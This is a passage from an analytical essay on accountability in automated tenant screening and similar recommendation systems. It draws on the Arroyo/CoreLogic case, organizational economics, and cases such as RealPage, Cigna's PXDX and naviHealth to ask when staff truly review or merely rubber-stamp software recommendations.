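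This describes the original refusal well. The site manager helped cause it, but she did not know what the charge was and may have had no power to accept Arroyo. Whoever chose the lookback period also helped cause it but had never heard of him. The CoreLogic worker who once sorted retail theft into a category had even less to do with him. Each has an excuse, though the executives' excuse is weaker because they arranged for the site manager not to know the charge.

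The explanation works less well after the regional manager went to the vice presidents, because only a few people were then involved, and they could have looked up the record and asked about the injury. Thompson also did not think that many hands excuse everyone. He rejected both blaming only the person at the top and blaming the whole organization, and wanted to judge individuals by what each had done. Here that would mean asking what each vice president knew and when, which the findings do not cover.

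The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced a different idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human closest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system. Elish's examples include the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on pilots who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected.

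The table does not support the site manager as a candidate, although she was closest to the software and had the least control over it. She was not a party to either case, and the settlement money came from WinnResidential and ArtSpace. The regional manager is a slightly better candidate because he signed the answer and a federal judge later found him not credible. But he lost credibility because of his own testimony, and the findings do not mention any penalty.

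Elish's idea does fit in one respect, because the system was protected. The District Court reasoned that CoreLogic was not responsible when WinnResidential's employees used CrimSAFE in a way that went against CoreLogic's training and their own policies. The site manager could not have followed that training without access to the record. Human error therefore helped shield the vendor, but the consequences fell on a company rather than on the site manager.

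Dan Davies, who writes about economics and finance, coined the term *accountability sink* in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). An organization creates one when it hands a decision to a rulebook or procedure in a way that keeps complaints from reaching anyone who can change the result. Davies gives the example of an airline passenger who has lost a flight and complains to the gate attendant. The attendant did not make the policy and cannot change it, and the passenger has nobody else to talk to.

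Carmen Arroyo had a similar experience in 2016. The site manager referred her to CoreLogic, but CoreLogic maintained that it had not made the decision and could not explain it. The following year, the regional manager answered that applicants should go back to CoreLogic for the details.

Of the three, the accountability sink explains the most, because it accounts for the delay as well as the refusal. The problem of many hands can explain how a bad decision was made on April 26, but a mistake made in ignorance should be easy to correct once someone supplies the missing facts. Correcting this one took a year of calls, an advocacy group and a state investigation. WinnResidential accepted Arroyo ten days after the hearing, which suggests that the complaint persuaded people her calls had not. The charge had also been withdrawn two months earlier, so the hearing may not have been the only cause.

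This explanation has a problem too, because in a true accountability sink the objection never reaches anyone with power. The regional manager did pass Carmen Arroyo's objection to vice presidents, and the company still did not change its answer. They may have received only a summary and never learned how serious her son's injury was. If they knew and refused him anyway, then from that point only the company's silence hid who made the decision.

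### The case that the executives decided

On the rival reading, WinnResidential's executives made this refusal. They had decided to turn away people with a recent theft charge, and Arroyo had one. The District Court listed four choices that belonged to the housing provider: who received the records, which records mattered, how staff reviewed them, and when to accept someone. CoreLogic had no power over any individual application. The site manager's ignorance is consistent with this reading because the executives chose to keep the manager uninformed.

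The events of April 2016 support it. On April 4, HUD issued guidance that a landlord could not justify excluding people because of arrests that had not led to convictions. CoreLogic emailed the guidance to its customers on April 15 and recommended that they review their criteria with lawyers. WinnResidential's executive vice president replied the next day that she would discuss it with the legal department. CoreLogic's account manager also told WinnResidential what other customers were doing, such as setting up review boards. On April 26, the site manager screened Arroyo under the existing settings.

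WinnResidential changed its CrimSAFE settings in May 2016 and again in July, according to facts agreed on by Connecticut Fair Housing Center and CoreLogic. They did not specify what changed or whether Arroyo would have passed under the new settings. The timing shows that particular people were responsible for the criteria, knew of a possible problem with them and could change them. It does not by itself show neglect, because ten days is not long for a legal review.

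They could also give instructions to the vendor. After a review meeting in January 2019, CoreLogic's relationship manager sent WinnResidential's executives a list of tasks. One of her own was to change the lookback period for a group of convictions to 10 years. The people she would make the change for were named at the top of the same document, a written record that a landlord who turns applicants away on instinct doesn't leave.

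This is persuasive about the executives' authority. They had the right to set the rule, the means to check its results and the power to make an exception, and their company paid when the refusal went wrong. It is less persuasive about who could be named, and by whom. Carmen Arroyo had only a site manager and a phone number. The executive vice president explained the company's arrangements under oath in March 2022, nearly six years after the refusal, in a lawsuit against another party.

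In the message it chose for CrimSAFE, WinnResidential told its staff to check the records and follow the building's policies before doing anything else, so its own procedure called for someone to consider Arroyo's case between the match and the refusal. The rival reading also leaves out this step, because it treats the refusal as the application of a rule the executives had already made. The executives can answer for the lookback period, but the findings do not identify anyone who considered Arroyo's case.

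## How authority, judgment and decision rights separate

After her employer buys screening software, a leasing agent keeps her job title, takes applications and tells people whether they can have the apartment, but she may no longer have much influence over the answer. Political scientists and economists have described this kind of change in other organizations, some of them long before landlords could buy software that recommends whether to accept an applicant.

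### Acting on someone else's conclusion

In *The Proverbs of Administration*, the political scientist Herbert Simon (1946) defined accepting authority as letting another person's decision guide what you do, whatever you think of its merits. His example is a fireman, who does not choose between a hose and an extinguisher because his officers choose for him. Simon thought this was useful because an organization can leave each decision to whoever is most expert in it.

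On this definition, a leasing agent who would have confirmed "decline" regardless of what was in the file has accepted authority, even if she agrees with the result. An agent who read the file and reached the same view has used her own judgment instead. Both click the same button, so a record of clicks cannot show the difference.

Simon also noticed that authority can be limited to particular matters and does not have to follow the chain of command. An officer who follows the accounting department's rules for requisitions is under that department's authority on requisitions, although nobody there is his boss. Similarly, a leasing agent can be under the screening company's authority on whether a record belongs to the applicant, and under her own executives' authority on how old a charge must be before it stops counting. A contract stating that the landlord makes all decisions settles some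 legal questions, but it does not change whose conclusion the agent acts on.

In *Organizations*, March and Simon (1958) used the term *uncertainty absorption* for what happens when people pass on their conclusions without the evidence. The recipient then cannot check a conclusion or tell how doubtful it was.

Suppose a screening company finds a court record with the applicant's name and year of birth but a different middle initial. A careful researcher might call this a probable match, but the software has to either count it as a match or ignore it. If the software counts it, the agent sees the same "Record(s) Found" that she would see for a perfect match. Scores lose their uncertainty in a similar way, since a "decline" looks equally certain whether the score is just below the threshold or far below it.

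Large organizations need summaries because a regional manager with dozens of buildings cannot reread every file. A summary does little harm if the recipient can open the file when something looks odd. WinnResidential's site manager could not open Mikhail Arroyo's file, so she had no way to learn of the doubts about his record.

### Four steps in a decision

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen examined how large companies survive when the people who run them bear little of the loss from a bad decision. They divided the decision process into four steps: initiation (proposing something), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out), and monitoring (measuring decision makers' performance and rewarding them accordingly). They argued that these companies survive partly because the people who initiate and implement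 decisions are not the ones who ratify and monitor them.

A landlord with four apartments handles every step of screening herself. Fama and Jensen considered this efficient in a small organization where one person has most of the relevant information, provided she also bears most of the financial risk. At a large management company, screening involves one decision about the rule and another about the applicant, and different parties carry out the steps in each decision.

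| Step | The rule, such as a three-year lookback period for theft charges | The applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | The screening company offers options and defaults, and executives choose among them | The software returns a recommendation |
| Ratification | Executives approve the settings | Site staff click to confirm, or a regional manager rules on an exception; with automatic letters, possibly nobody |
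| Implementation | Someone at either company enters the settings | Site staff tell the applicant, or the software emails a letter |
| Monitoring | Executives, often using the screening company's reports | A regional manager, if anyone |

An owner who hires a management company may take none of these steps, although the owner gains or loses from the result.

Executives can see the whole rule they ratify, but site staff may have to ratify a refusal after seeing only its conclusion. When that happens, their ratification doesn't provide the check that Fama and Jensen had in mind.

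Executives can also tell much more easily when their screening settings are too lenient than when they are too strict. A tenant who stops paying rent appears in the company's accounts, but a refused applicant who would have paid every month does not. Empty apartments can be a sign that the settings are too strict, but strict settings are unlikely to leave apartments empty in a city where ten people apply for each one.

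Fama and Jensen's reason for leaving part of a decision to people lower down was that those people have *specific information*, meaning detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on. A leasing agent may know that an applicant missed payments because he lost his job in March, and that he found a better one in May. Executives cannot write that into the software's settings in advance. If they want the company to use it, they have to let the agent make exceptions or give her a quick way to reach someone who can.

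### How often the recommendation decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how the right to decide separates from control over what happens. A principal has formal authority to choose a project, and an agent recommends one. At first, neither knows what the projects are worth. The principal learns this with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and each can raise their own probability by working harder.

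If the principal learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best and does not need the recommendation. If only the agent learns them, she approves whatever he recommends. She does this even though his favorite may not be hers, because it is still likely to do her some good and a blind choice could be disastrous. The agent then has real authority without formal authority, and the probability of this is

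(1 − *E*) × *e*.

If neither learns the facts, they do nothing. The principal's expected gain is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the burden of her effort. *B* is what she gains from her favorite project. The number *α*, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of *B* she can expect from the agent's favorite, so it measures how closely their interests agree.

Suppose the principal is the manager of a rental building, who has the right to accept or refuse applicants, and the agent is the screening software. She studies one file in ten, so *E* is 0.1. The software returns a result for 98% of applications, so *e* is 0.98. Its recommendation then has real authority in 0.9 × 0.98, or about 88%, of cases. If she studies half the files, the figure falls to 0.5 × 0.98, or 49%. Her title and her right to overrule the software are the same in both examples.

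The 88% does not measure how many decisions were bad. If she would agree with nine results out of ten after reading the files, she would have decided differently in about 9% of all applications when she studies one file in ten, and in about 5% when she studies half.

The calculation also assumes that she picks files without regard to the result. If the software instead recommends refusing 10% of applicants and she studies exactly those files, she still reads only one file in ten, but she considers every applicant the software would turn away. A landlord who says that staff review 10% of files has therefore revealed very little unless he also says which files they review.

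Overload and urgency both lower *E* in the model. A superior with many subordinates learns less about each one's work, and a superior who loses money by waiting investigates less before approving. Both conditions are common in renting, where a regional manager covers many buildings and an empty apartment earns nothing. Gans (2017) applied similar reasoning to machines in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, under the heading "real machine authority". If human judgment gets worse as a person oversees more situations, the machine has control beyond some number of situations.

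An uninformed principal still has some power. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can withhold approval until the agent rules out the project that would hurt her, provided he can prove what he knows. A property manager could likewise decline to confirm a refusal until somebody shows her the court record. This works only if the screening company or her own executives are willing to share it.

Aghion and Tirole's account of the agent only partly fits screening software. Their agent has interests of his own and works harder when his boss is less likely to overrule him, so they conclude that a firm can benefit from keeping its bosses overloaded. Software has no interests and searches just as thoroughly whether or not anyone reads the file, so this argument for light supervision does not apply to it. They also had nonroutine decisions in mind, while most screening applies criteria that somebody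 chose in advance.

The people who configure the software have interests, since a screening company wants to keep its customers and executives want the rent paid and no discrimination suits. The principal in the model is the boss, but the property manager works for those executives. When she approves a recommendation without reading the file, she is applying the rule the executives chose, so they have not lost control. The 88% could just as well measure the executives' authority over her.

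### When a firm should let the employee decide

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model in a way that fits this hierarchy better. A firm oversees an employee and an AI system and gives one of them the final say. When the AI has the facts, it identifies the option the firm would prefer. The employee has to make an effort to learn the facts, and he prefers the option that suits him best.

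The AI learns the facts with probability *r*. (Athey and colleagues call this *E*, which here already stands for the manager's probability.) If the employee has the final say, his benefit from learning the facts is proportional to 1 − *rβ*, where *β* is the fraction of his own best outcome that he gets from the AI's choice. If the AI has the final say, his benefit is proportional to 1 − *r*, because his knowledge matters only when the AI has failed to learn the facts. Since *β* is at most 1, he tries at least as hard when the decision is his. Under either arrangement he tries less as the AI improves, and he may "fall asleep at the wheel" if it is very good.

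For example, let *r* be 0.8 and *β* be 0.5. With a simple formula for the cost of effort, the employee learns the facts 60% of the time if he has the final say and 20% if he does not. Count the firm's best outcome as 1, and suppose the employee's choices are worth 0.9 to it on average. The firm gets 0.86 by letting him decide and about 0.84 by letting the AI decide, so it should leave the decision with him. If his choices are worth only 0.7, the figures are 0.74 and 0.83, and the firm should give the AI the final say.

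One example of a poorly aligned employee in the model is a hiring manager who wants to discriminate by race or gender. The model therefore supports the argument that a firm can have good reason to take decisions away from its staff. More surprisingly, it also implies that a firm may do better with a less reliable AI than it could get, because the employee will then stay alert.

A leasing agent who has to click to confirm the software's result but cannot make an exception does not have the final say. Her click lets the firm claim that a person took part, but she has no reason to study the file. If the firm wants her to make that effort, it has to let her judgment change some results.

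Athey and colleagues present a theory and do not test it on real employees. Their model also leaves out the applicant, so a wrongful refusal matters only if it harms the firm or the employee, for example through a lawsuit or a month of lost rent. An arrangement that is best for the firm may still be bad for rejected applicants.

### From the clerk's desk to the system's designers

Dutch student grants show how staff can gradually lose their discretion while keeping formal responsibility. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials originally decided who deserved a grant and how much. They could award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department saw one student arrive by car and decided the student could pay for his own education.

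The office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first for things such as storing data and printing decisions. To print decisions from a template, it had to standardize the earlier steps by defining categories of decision and then specifying what information each category required. By the early 1980s, officers could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. They were still formally responsible for assessing applications, but in practice they "merely pressed a button". After a new law in 1986, data-entry workers replaced most of the officers, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected.

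The law still contained vague terms, and the job of interpreting them passed to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the statute into decision trees. Bovens and Zouridis regard them as the successors of the front-line officials, because their choices determine what the policy does in practice. For example, they had to translate the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court rejected their interpretation. A designer's reading of a rule affects every student it covers, not just those whom an official with a grudge against car owners happened to notice.

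Applicants also gained from the change, because officials could no longer penalize a student for arriving by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions became legally much sounder when expert systems fully supported them, and that most errors occurred where the system gave only partial support and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis therefore suggest that an official working from a screen may be worse than either a traditional official or full automation. Tenant screening that ends with an agent's click is close to this middle arrangement.

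Full automation has its own drawback, as Dutch speeding fines illustrate. Before 1990, a driver who convincingly showed that a traffic sign had been missing could get the prosecutor to reduce the fine. The law no longer allowed this under the automated system that followed, which treated every driver alike but could be unfair to one who had no sign to read.

Bovens and Zouridis limit their argument to large agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed laws. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extended the description to organizations that use data science to decide where to intervene. A management company with 100,000 apartments is similar in scale to those large agencies, but no legislature wrote its criteria. An American renter refused by a private landlord also usually lacks the kind of appeal open to a Dutch student, who could object to the grants office, have a person review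 the case, and then go to an administrative court.

### Three places authority can go

When site staff lose control over a decision, the screening company can determine it through the design of its software, or executives can determine it through the settings they choose. The applicant's case may also go unreviewed. Knowing which of these happened helps correct a bad refusal, because executives can shorten a lookback period themselves but have to ask the screening company to change how it matches names.

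The screening company has authority over results to the extent that they depend on choices only it makes, such as how closely names must match or how much weight a score gives to an old debt. One test is to run the same applicants through two versions of the product with identical settings. If many recommendations change, the company's analysts have been deciding more than their customers may realize. It would also help to know how many customers keep the default settings, and whether anyone at the management company can explain why one applicant scored lower than another.

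Comparing companies that use the same software can show the effect of their executives' settings. If the same applicant passes at one company and fails at another, the settings made the difference. A dated log of changes, with the name of the person who approved each one, would show who was responsible. Emails or minutes that give reasons would be better evidence, because an executive who approved a default without reading it had formal authority but let the vendor choose.

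Either of these is possible when no one reviewed the record. The most direct evidence of whether someone did would be an access log showing whether anyone opened the record before the refusal went out. The time between the recommendation and the refusal is weaker evidence, because although a gap of four seconds rules out a careful reading, a gap of two days may only mean the agent was off work.

Counting overrides is an imperfect way to measure real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest a similar measure but warn that people who expect a superior to overrule them may stop making proposals. Leasing agents who have had several exceptions refused may likewise stop asking, so a count of zero could result from excellent settings or from discouraged staff.

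A blind review could separate these explanations. The management company would give trained reviewers complete files without the software's recommendations, then compare their decisions with the software's. If the decisions nearly always matched, applicants lost little when nobody opened their files. If they often differed because reviewers objected to the same rule, executives could change that setting. If they differed because reviewers relied on facts particular to one applicant, a new setting would not help, and someone with the power to make exceptions would have to read the file.

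## What accepting and overruling cost the person at the screen

An employee who can make exceptions may still rarely do so, because accepting the software's recommendation is less work and less risky for her. Her employer largely controls the amount of work and risk, because it decides what staff can see, how many steps an override takes, and whose choices managers question afterwards.

Suppose a leasing agent sees "decline" and thinks the result is wrong. To overrule it, she has to write a justification and call her regional manager, a burden of 5 units. There is also a 10% chance that the tenant stops paying rent and her manager blames her, a burden of 100 units. The expected burden of overruling is 5 + (0.10 × 100) = 15 units.

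Accepting the software's refusal takes no effort, and there is a 0.5% chance that the applicant complains and somebody traces the refusal to her. A discrimination complaint is serious, so the blame would count as 400 units, and the expected cost of accepting is 0.005 × 400 = 2 units. She accepts, even though being blamed for a wrongful refusal would be four times as bad as being blamed for a bad tenant. She would overrule the software only if turning away someone she thinks is qualified bothered her by more than 13 units.

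These numbers are invented, but employers and vendors have adopted real procedures that change each of them.

### Missing records and missing options

An agent who cannot open a record has to find someone who can before she can dispute it. WinnResidential's site staff could not open records because executives worried about the influence of leasing commissions. In the example, finding that person might raise the effort of overruling from 5 units to 20, and the agent would still have little to write in her justification.

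Staff can also lack a way to enter the answer they want. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, used the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool to review GPS tags worn by people on immigration bail. A caseworker typed in the details, and the tool calculated a "harm score" that set the minimum time on an ankle tag. It recommended either keeping the ankle tag or switching to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner. *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), by the campaign group Privacy International, found no recommendation to end monitoring and no standard form for doing so, although the training materials told caseworkers to consider whether tagging was proportionate at all.

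The Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews between May 22 and August 14, 2023, and ended monitoring in 0.9% of them, or about 16. Privacy International treats this as a sign of defective oversight. The rate could be low for that reason, or because most of the people reviewed met the criteria for monitoring. A better test would be to add an "end monitoring" option and see how often caseworkers chose it.

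The Home Office said it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it made reviews more efficient. Privacy International disputes that the Home Office stopped using it, citing a Home Office letter from May 2024 that referred to a recommendation from an automated support tool in one person's case.

### Reasons for rejecting but not for accepting

The Home Office has another tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends people for enforcement steps. The Home Office has redacted many of the steps, but they appear to include preparing someone for removal from the country and detaining someone who comes in to report. A caseworker must accept or reject each recommendation or, in some versions of the tool, put it on hold.

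To reject an IPIC recommendation, an official has to select a reason from a menu and update other Home Office systems so that IPIC does not recommend the same person again. She can accept a recommendation without giving a reason. In the version of IPIC used to prepare removals, she has 20 days to change a rejection but only 5 to change an acceptance.

According to the training materials, the reasons caseworkers give for overruling a recommendation help identify problems in the rules or the data. This is sensible, but the Home Office learns only about the errors caseworkers catch, because a caseworker who accepts a bad recommendation leaves no explanation that could reveal the mistake.

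Choosing from a menu may take little effort. The Home Office's own evaluation found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often, which is quick but gives no explanation. Updating the other systems probably takes longer. The evaluation also recorded an "increased accepted rate" compared with earlier ways of working. Privacy International cites this as evidence that the design encourages rubber-stamping, but staff would also accept more recommendations if IPIC found more suitable cases. Knowing how many accepted recommendations were right would help to distinguish between these explanations.

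The Home Office denies that it pushes staff to agree. In a reply reproduced in the *Decision notice* (2024) of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, the department said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject unsuitable ones. It added that nothing happens after an acceptance until someone enters the action in the main casework system. Privacy International's submission describes acceptance as leading to action, but it also quotes a training guide that supports the Home Office on this point. According to the guide, accepting someone for digital reporting does not set it up automatically.

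The ICO accepted the Home Office's account in November 2024 while deciding whether the Home Office could withhold documents from a freedom of information request, but it did not investigate how caseworkers used IPIC. Privacy International asked it to do that in August 2025, as the group announced in *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*. The ICO does not appear to have ruled on the complaint.

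### Taking an override to the boss

RealPage sells software that recommends rents, often to the same management companies that buy screening reports. In August 2024 the U.S. Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords were using the software to share confidential data and avoid competing on price. The suit also addressed what happened when a property manager disagreed with a recommended rent.

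The government's complaint (Federal Register, 2025) alleged that two RealPage products, AIRM and YieldStar, made recommendations easy to accept and "More Difficult and Time-Consuming To Decline". A manager who wanted a different rent had to give a business reason, which a RealPage pricing advisor then considered. An advisor who disagreed could take the matter to the manager's superior. The complaint described these advisors as a "Check and Balance" on property managers.

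Escalation exposes an employee to scrutiny for an override even if it turns out well. When the leasing agent in the example exempts an applicant, her manager might blame her months later if the applicant stops paying rent. When a pricing advisor escalates a manager's rejection of a price, the manager's boss learns immediately that the manager disagreed with a specialist. If the manager accepts the price, her boss has no reason to ask her about it.

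The government also alleged that RealPage pushed clients to turn on "auto-accept", which approves recommendations without anyone clicking. A manager then doesn't have to do anything to accept a recommended rent, but has to notice it and intervene to overrule it. CoreLogic's delayed refusal emails put leasing staff in a similar position.

RealPage called the allegations baseless, according to Multifamily Executive's *Justice Department Sues RealPage for Alleged Algorithmic Pricing Scheme*. The company agreed to settle in November 2025, so no court decided whether the government was right about overrides. The proposed judgment would bar RealPage from impeding a landlord who wants to reject or override a price. Auto-accept would have to work within limits the user sets, as the law firm Reed Smith explained, and a court-appointed monitor would check compliance, according to the Justice Department.

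After a period for public comment, a federal judge has to consider whether such a settlement is in the public interest. *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), submitted in February by the American Antitrust Institute, a competition advocacy group, repeated the complaint's points about auto-accept and about rejecting recommended prices. Lawsuits by state attorneys general and lawsuits against other pricing companies were still going on that month.

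A landlord can have a good reason to discourage managers from overriding the software's price. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) compared buildings that used pricing software with similar buildings that did not. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, the buildings with software charged lower rents and filled more of their apartments. A manager who rejected a recommended rent cut in those years could have cost the owner money and kept tenants out.

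The same economists also found evidence that users of the software set rents as if to maximize their joint profits, which added about $25 a month to the average rent in 2019. They studied buildings rather than individual managers' decisions, so their results do not show how much of either effect depended on making overrides difficult.

### Denials in bulk

The health insurer Cigna made denying a claim so quick that its doctors had little reason to review it carefully. Its PXDX system checked whether Cigna covered the treatment for the diagnosis on the claim. If so, the system approved payment, and if not, a Cigna doctor could deny the claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file.

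The news organizations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum obtained internal records showing that doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied about 60,000 in one month. At the average speed, this would have taken her 20 hours. At five minutes each, it would have taken 5,000 hours, roughly a month's work for 30 doctors.

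*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, in Becker's Payer Issues, quotes a former Cigna doctor: "We literally click and submit." The doctor said 50 claims took 10 seconds. Opening even one file would take longer than denying the whole batch. Cigna could discourage reading without a time limit, just by giving doctors more claims than they could read and letting them sign without reading.

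Cigna replied that the system lets it pay claims quickly and gives its doctors time for more complex reviews, and that a denial should not cost patients extra if they use doctors in its network. Maya Miller, one of the reporters, agreed in an interview carried by OPB, a public broadcaster, that the system approves some claims automatically, but she was concerned about the claims it marked for denial. In its reply, Cigna reasonably defends the automatic approvals but does not explain what a doctor's signature adds to a denial when the doctor has not read the file.

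In 2023 Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to Cigna that its reviews seemed to leave patients paying for care their insurance should have covered, ProPublica reported. She inferred this from appeals in another part of Cigna's business, so her letter is weak evidence of how many PXDX denials were wrong. Cigna members sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case continue.

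### Targets for agreeing with a prediction

A target can make it risky for employees to disagree with the software, even when they have the file and the time to read it. naviHealth, a company owned by UnitedHealth Group, managed care for older patients recovering in nursing homes after a hospital stay. Its software, nH Predict, estimated how many days each patient would need. In November 2023, Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later tightened this to 1%. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

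For example, a case manager might have ten patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days. If the target applies to the total of 200 days, a 3% margin gives her six extra days to distribute and a 1% margin gives her two. A patient who needs five more days fits within the 3% margin, but with a 1% margin the case manager has to send other patients home a total of three days early or miss her target. If the target applies to each patient separately, a 1% margin allows less than five extra hours per patient.

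UnitedHealth replied that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It said that the prediction is a guide for families and care providers, and that its doctors decide coverage under Medicare rules. Even if this is true, the target could still have affected care, because the staff who had to meet it managed patients' cases and could influence when a review took place and what the doctor learned.

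Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract continue. He was deciding whether the case could go forward, so he did not determine how closely staff had followed the predictions.

### Experiments on delegation and blame

These cases show how employers and vendors arranged the work, but not how much fear of blame affected employees' choices. Laboratory experiments can isolate that effect better because researchers control who decides and who can punish whom.

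In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher ran an experiment with volunteers in groups of four. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or give 9 each to herself and the second player and 1 each to the other two. She could also leave the choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unequal split. Afterwards, one of the other two players could pay to take points away from others.

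When the first player chose the unequal split herself, the receivers punished mainly her. When she handed the choice to the second player, who picked the same split, they punished mainly the second player. The first player had still gained just as much and could have prevented the result by choosing the equal split herself. Delegating protected her from much of the blame, which gave players a reason to delegate.

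In a management company, the first player most resembles the executives, who can choose to pass decisions down. The leasing agent is closer to the second player, but the second player was free to choose the equal split. An agent who can only confirm a "decline" lacks that freedom and might still be blamed. The experiment did not test this, and its players had no boss, no job to lose and no recommendation to follow.

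*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Nils Köbis and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting, and between 12% and 16% were honest when they only set the machine a goal on a scale from maximum accuracy to maximum profit.

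One explanation is that a person who sets a goal can profit from a lie without telling it or spelling it out. This is relevant to the 13 units of discomfort that would make the leasing agent overrule the software. If people feel less responsible for what a machine does on their behalf, executives who choose a score threshold may feel less discomfort about a refusal than executives who have to write down that a dropped shoplifting charge counts for two years.

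The die-roll results are hard to extrapolate to leasing agents. The participants instructed the machine themselves, whereas a leasing agent receives a recommendation based on someone else's instructions. The participants were also tempted to cheat for money, while a leasing agent paid by commission would usually gain from accepting the applicant. Neither experiment shows that employees follow software to avoid blame. A study of that would need to vary the consequences real staff face for overruling the software and keep the rest of their work the same.

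### Which rules reverse the choice

In the example, making overrides easier does not change what the agent does. The table shows her expected costs under different rules.

| Rule | Overruling | Accepting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 15 | 2 | Accept |
| No justification or phone call needed to overrule | 10 | 2 | Accept |
| No blame for an exception with written reasons | 5 | 2 | Accept |
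| The same work for accepting as for overruling | 15 | 7 | Accept |
| The same work for both, and the chance of blame for an exception cut to 1% | 6 | 7 | Overrule |
| Audits raise the chance of blame for a wrongful refusal to 4% | 15 | 16 | Overrule |

Of the changes here, only audits would reverse her choice on their own. The chance of blame for a wrongful refusal has to rise above 3.75%, since 3.75% of 400 is 15. Rereading a sample of refusals every month could raise it that far. But if the auditor also blamed staff for reasonable refusals, they might start accepting applicants they expected to default.

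The table leaves out the reason employers make overrides difficult. An agent who can waive a criterion freely can do it for friends, or for people who remind her of herself. She might excuse an old debt for a White applicant but not for a Black applicant with the same debt, which is the kind of discrimination HUD's guidance warned about. Each exception could look generous on its own, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared the applicants who received exceptions with those who did not. A 10% chance of being blamed for a bad tenant does little to prevent this, because a favored applicant may still pay the rent.

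Written reasons make the comparison possible, so there is a good case for requiring them when staff depart from a recommendation. They are less useful if staff explain only departures, because a reviewer could then read why the agent excused one applicant's debt but not why she didn't excuse the other's. Requiring a short reason for refusals too would help the reviewer find favoritism and remove part of the agent's incentive to accept a refusal she thinks is wrong.

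The extra work would be modest in some fields and very large in others. Five minutes on each of WinnResidential's 762 matches in 2018 would have taken its staff about 64 hours. Five minutes on each PXDX denial at Cigna's 2022 volume would have taken 25,000 hours in two months, the full-time work of about 70 doctors. An insurer with that many denials could give reasons for a random sample of them, approve more claims automatically, or hire more doctors.

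## What studies show about following recommendations

Suppose a property manager confirms 97 of 100 recommendations from her screening software in a month. She may have read every file and thought the software was wrong three times. Or she may have thought it was wrong fifteen times and let twelve of those go because overruling it was too much trouble. Her employer's records would look the same either way. Finding out whether she defers to the software requires knowing what she would have decided without it.

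### Agreement and deference

*Deference* means following a recommendation that one would have rejected on one's own reading of the case. The rate depends on two numbers: how often the person would disagree with the software if she decided alone (*d*), and how often she actually overrides it (*o*). The share of disagreements in which she gives way is

(*d* − *o*) / *d*.

If a reviewer would disagree with the software's recommendation in 15% of cases but overrides it in only 3%, she defers in 80% of the cases where she would disagree (12 out of every 15). An override log records only the 3%, so someone who has only the log can't rule out almost any rate of deference.

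| Cases in which she would disagree | Cases she overrides | Share of disagreements in which she gives way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 3 | 0% |
| 5 in 100 | 3 | 40% |
| 15 in 100 | 3 | 80% |
| 30 in 100 | 3 | 90% |

One way to measure how often recommendations change decisions is to have staff write down a decision before they see the recommendation. This may change their behavior, since people who have committed to an answer can be reluctant to drop it. Another way is to hide the recommendation from some staff at random and compare the two groups. The comparison shows the overall effect on decisions but not which ones changed, and it misses changes that cancel out.

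A high rate of deference doesn't mean that the decisions were bad. The 80% measures only how often the manager gave way to the software. If the software was right in nine of the twelve cases in which she gave way, her deference improved nine decisions and made three worse.

### Landlords reading screening reports

The experiment closest to a real rental decision appears in *Which Information Matters?* (2022). Wonyoung So, then at MIT, recruited 209 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. All said they were renting out property in the United States. For each of 25 invented screening reports, they chose to accept the applicant, refuse, or accept with a security deposit of up to three months' rent. The reports had no names from which the landlords could guess an applicant's race.

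Five of the 25 applicants had no record. Ten had a record that So classed as medium-risk, such as an arrest, a misdemeanor conviction, or an eviction case that a court had dismissed. The other ten had a high-risk record, such as a felony conviction or a court order to leave a home. The landlords saw the reports in one of three versions. The first showed only that a record existed, much like CrimSAFE's "Record(s) Found". The second showed a risk score of low, medium or high, with the details behind a link. The third showed the details and no score.

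The table gives the share of applicants whom landlords accepted, with or without a deposit, calculated from the odds that So published.

| Applicant's record | Record exists, no details | Risk score, details behind a link | Details, no score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| Medium risk | 74% | 62% | 72% |
| High risk | 73% | 39% | 60% |

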